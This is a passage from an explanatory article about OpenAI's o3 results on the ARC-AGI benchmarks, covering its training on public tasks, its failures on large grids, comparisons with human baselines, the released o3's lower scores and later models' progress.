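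The token counts support Lambert's view. The high-compute run used tens of millions of tokens per task because it made 1,024 attempts of about 56,000 tokens each, not, as Chollet thought, because a search had to explore an enormous number of paths. Attempts in the low-compute run were equally long, and a single model can write 56,000 tokens in one go. An evaluator could still have chosen among the finished attempts.

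*Beating ARC the hard way* (2024), a blog post by someone who worked with o3's developers but not on the model, is the closest thing to an inside account. It describes o3 proposing solutions, testing them in its chain of thought and trying again until one works, and sometimes considering giving up and guessing. This is a kind of search, but o3 does it all within a single chain and evaluates the solutions itself.

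On either account, Chollet pointed out a weakness in o3: its chains of thought can't be tested by running them on the demonstrations, as a Python program can. A model has to judge whether the reasoning is right, and it may judge badly on unfamiliar problems.

### Training on ARC tasks

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained o3-preview on 75% of the public training set, or 300 of the 400 tasks. (ARC Prize later wrote "75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset", but presumably meant the training set. 75% of the full dataset would be 750 tasks, including some from the evaluation sets.) ARC Prize labeled the scores "tuned" on its chart, but it never tested a version without this training.

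Some people thought o3's training on similar puzzles undermined the result. *ARC-AGI is a genuine AGI test but o3 cheated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the puzzles are a good test because almost nobody writes out the reasoning for them, so a model has to learn each one from very little data. A model that has practised on similar puzzles avoids much of that difficulty. Mitchell made a milder version of this objection in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* She had liked the benchmark partly because a solver shouldn't need training on this kind of puzzle, and she wanted to know whether o3 could do as well without that training.

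OpenAI staff replied that the ARC tasks were a tiny fraction of o3's training data and that the company had not given the final model any extra training for the benchmark. The other defence is that the public training set is meant to be used for training. Chollet and colleagues write that its tasks are meant to expose test-takers to all the basic concepts they will need. Contestants on Kaggle also trained on them, often with many altered copies. Each hidden task has its own rule, so memorising 300 training answers would not solve it.

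This is a good answer to the charge of cheating, but it doesn't show how much the training helped. Three hundred tasks could teach a model how the grids work and what kind of rule to look for. OpenAI has not said whether it used them in reinforcement learning. If it did, the model could have practised each one many times, and a tiny share of the data could have had a large effect. The problem is worst for comparisons with GPT-4o, which had no known training of this kind, while comparisons with the Kaggle entries are fairer in this respect.

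### The tasks it failed

ARC Prize described the 34 public tasks that o3-preview failed in the high-compute run as straightforward for humans. In *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, Bober-Irizar looked for a pattern by sorting the tasks by the total number of cells in their demonstration grids. Models before o3 did badly on tasks with more than about 512 cells, while o3's limit was perhaps 4,096.

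Most of the tasks have around 1,000 cells, so a model will fail most of the benchmark, however well it reasons, until it can handle grids of that size. It can then suddenly attempt most of the tasks. Bober-Irizar called this a threshold effect and thought it might have exaggerated o3's gain.

Bober-Irizar found that people's success rates did not depend on grid size in H-ARC, a study in which about ten online crowd workers tried each public task. Larger grids were probably harder for o3 because a language model receives the grid as one long string of digits, in which two cells that touch vertically may be 60 tokens apart. In several of the failures, o3 clearly used the right idea but skipped a row or produced a grid of the wrong size.

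His enlargement test with o1-mini supports the same conclusion. He doubled every row and column in 39 tasks that the model could solve, and it solved only 8 of the enlarged versions. It's unclear how much of this weakness remained in o3.

If Bober-Irizar is right, earlier models were probably better at reasoning than their scores implied, and o3's gain came partly from reading grids better. But some of the failures on easy tasks that Chollet held against o3 would also be reading errors. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that perception is the bottleneck in ARC-style benchmarks generally. The OpenAI employee argues in the post that o3's score is more impressive than it looks, because most people could not solve these puzzles at all if they saw only the digits.

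### Was it better than people?

The answer depends on which people.

| Solver | Tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Two human testers | Private set | 97% and 98% |
| Crowd workers, on average | Public evaluation set | 64% |
| o3-preview, low-compute run | Public evaluation set | 82.8% |
| o3-preview, high-compute run | Public evaluation set | 91.5% |

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) cites the crowd-worker average from H-ARC. Both o3-preview runs scored well above that average on the same tasks but below the two testers, whose tasks were probably somewhat harder.

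Neither human figure is a very good baseline. Bober-Irizar noted that crowd workers may have a financial incentive to work quickly rather than carefully, and two testers are too few to be representative. Chollet and colleagues list the lack of reliable human data among the benchmark's flaws, though they also write that o3-preview passed "the nominal human baseline". They think highly intelligent people could solve over 97% of the tasks without much effort. So o3-preview did better than a typical crowd worker, but probably worse than a capable person who was trying.

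### Trial and error, or the right idea?

Pfister and Jud (2025), in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, object to the benchmark itself. Both work at Lab42, which hosted the ARC contests of 2022 and 2023. They argue that brute-force search is possible because the rules all combine a small set of basic operations and the demonstrations let a solver check any candidate rule before answering. Most problems outside mathematics don't allow such checks. For example, pressing the wrong buttons on a coffee machine spoils the drink. Pfister and Jud conclude that o3 owed its score to knowledge and computing resources rather than intelligence.

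Their point about the benchmark is strong, because simple search programs had solved much of the private set by 2020. The conclusion about o3 is weaker, because it relies on Chollet's guess about how the model searched. The low-compute run scored 75.7% with six attempts per task. Each attempt could test a number of ideas, but far fewer than the thousands of programs that Greenblatt's method wrote, so the model must have been fairly good at choosing which rules to try. Mitchell at first called the high-compute run "brute-force compute" but then withdrew the phrase for much the same reason.

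She and her colleagues later tested whether o3 finds the rules the puzzle designers intended (Beger et al.). They used the released o3 because o3-preview was not available. The puzzles came from ConceptARC, a set of 480 easier puzzles in the same format, each about a simple concept such as "inside and outside". They asked o3 for both the answer grid and the rule in words, then classified the rules by hand.

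In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of the input, and o3 stated that rule. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 instead found the least common colours and chose the one with the second-smallest digit code. It got the right answer, but the codes are arbitrary, and the rule would fail if someone swapped the colours.

With medium reasoning effort and access to Python, o3 got 75.6% of the grids right, compared with 73% for people. But about 27% of its correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or not the intended one. For people, the figure was about 7%, or 9% excluding rules too unclear to classify.

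The difference is smaller across all the puzzles. Multiplying the two percentages shows that o3 solved about 55% of them with the intended rule, while people solved between 54% and 67%, depending on how one counts the unclear cases. The comparison is also uneven because people saw pictures and o3 saw digits. Beger and colleagues accept that people given digits might use some of the same shortcuts.

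When o3 worked from pictures, it got only 29% of the grids right, even with Python. It stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles, so it sometimes understood a puzzle but failed to draw the answer. This supports Bober-Irizar's view that part of the difficulty lies in handling the grid.

One or two test inputs may be too few to show that a solver has the right rule. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test inputs each and gave them to models that anyone can download. The best model got 63% of the inputs right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. However, the models' internal states for puzzles with the same kind of operation, such as moving or recolouring objects, clustered together even when the rules were quite different. The researchers took this as a sign of stable abstractions. The study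 didn't test o3, so its evidence about o3 is indirect.

### The released o3

In April 2025 ARC Prize tested the released o3 on the semi-private sets of both benchmarks:

| Reasoning effort | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 41% | 1.9% |
| Medium | 53% | 2.9% |
| High | No valid score | No valid score |

(At medium effort the model returned only 93 of the 100 ARC-AGI-1 answers. ARC Prize marked the other seven wrong, so the score could have been as high as 60%.)

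ARC Prize listed five differences from o3-preview:

- OpenAI used a different model, and a smaller one according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*.
- The released o3 could take images as input, while o3-preview handled only text.
- It had less test-time compute available.
- OpenAI said it had not trained the released o3 directly on ARC tasks, though the model had probably come across some of them online.
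- OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other product uses.

The fourth difference, the ARC training, could have caused the drop from 75.7% to 53%. But the other four differences could also have lowered the score, and there is no way to separate their effects.

The 53% score is more useful as evidence that the advance was real. An ordinary commercial product, not directly trained on the puzzles, scored about ten times as high as GPT-4o and roughly matched Berman's program-writing system. ARC Prize noted that typical models writing a single chain of thought had levelled off at around 30%.

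At high effort the model often timed out or failed to respond. It returned 37 of the 100 ARC-AGI-1 tasks and got 82% of those right. That looks close to the o3-preview scores but isn't comparable, because the model had in effect skipped many of the hard tasks. The answers that came back first were more accurate than the later ones, and the missing tasks tended to be ones that weaker models also failed. The model solved about 30 tasks, so its score on the full set could have been anywhere from 30% to 93%. ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard. It later recommended o3 at medium or high effort, in *Which AI reasoning model is best*, for anyone who wanted the highest accuracy regardless of cost.

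The ARC-AGI-2 scores were close to zero. Chollet and colleagues generally treat anything below 5% on that benchmark as noise. At least two ordinary people had solved each task, and people succeeded on 66% of the test inputs they attempted. Like o3, the ARChitects' contest entry did much worse on ARC-AGI-2, scoring 2.5% compared with 56% on ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-2 tasks combine several interacting rules, but they also tend to have larger grids, so they probably test perception more.

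### What later models did

The gap that Chollet had pointed to in December 2024 did not last long. By late 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% on ARC-AGI-2, and 54% with software from the startup Poetiq that had the model repeatedly revise its solutions, according to Chollet and colleagues. In December 2025 Poetiq reported 75% with GPT-5.2, though only on the public tasks, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). By December 2026 four contest teams had passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. GPT-5.2 Pro had already reached 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1, so by then both sets of puzzles had largely stopped distinguishing the best systems from people.

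ARC Prize has moved on to ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games without instructions, so players have to discover both the rules and the goal. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that people could solve all of the games and that the leading AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. ARC Prize still describes o1 and o3 as the first systems based on language models to show some *fluid intelligence*, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. But it now thinks that a model's fluid intelligence, unlike a person's, depends on how much it already knows about the subject.

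It also argues that newer models have learned the ARC format itself. While solving a puzzle, Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the digit 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Those are the standard ARC colours, but the prompt hadn't mentioned ARC or colours. A developer could also have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, perhaps millions of times. The hidden tasks would then resemble puzzles the model had trained on, even if the tasks themselves weren't in its training data. ARC Prize believes that something like this has happened to both benchmarks, but can't tell whether developers did it deliberately. Chollet and colleagues say they can't measure how much it helps.

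In a small experiment, Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "?" and "&" and gave GPT-5.2 the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks in both forms. It scored 77% and 81% in two runs with digits, and 63% and 67% with symbols. The puzzles were otherwise identical, so about 14 points seem to depend on the familiar encoding. However, the experiment doesn't rule out that some of the drop came from models handling strings of punctuation less well in general.

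It isn't clear how far any of this applies to o3-preview. It had trained on 300 real ARC tasks, but Chollet said at the time that, as far as he could tell, OpenAI had not generated artificial ones to raise the score. Swapping the digits for symbols would have been an easy way to check how much o3-preview relied on the format, but outside researchers never had access to the model.
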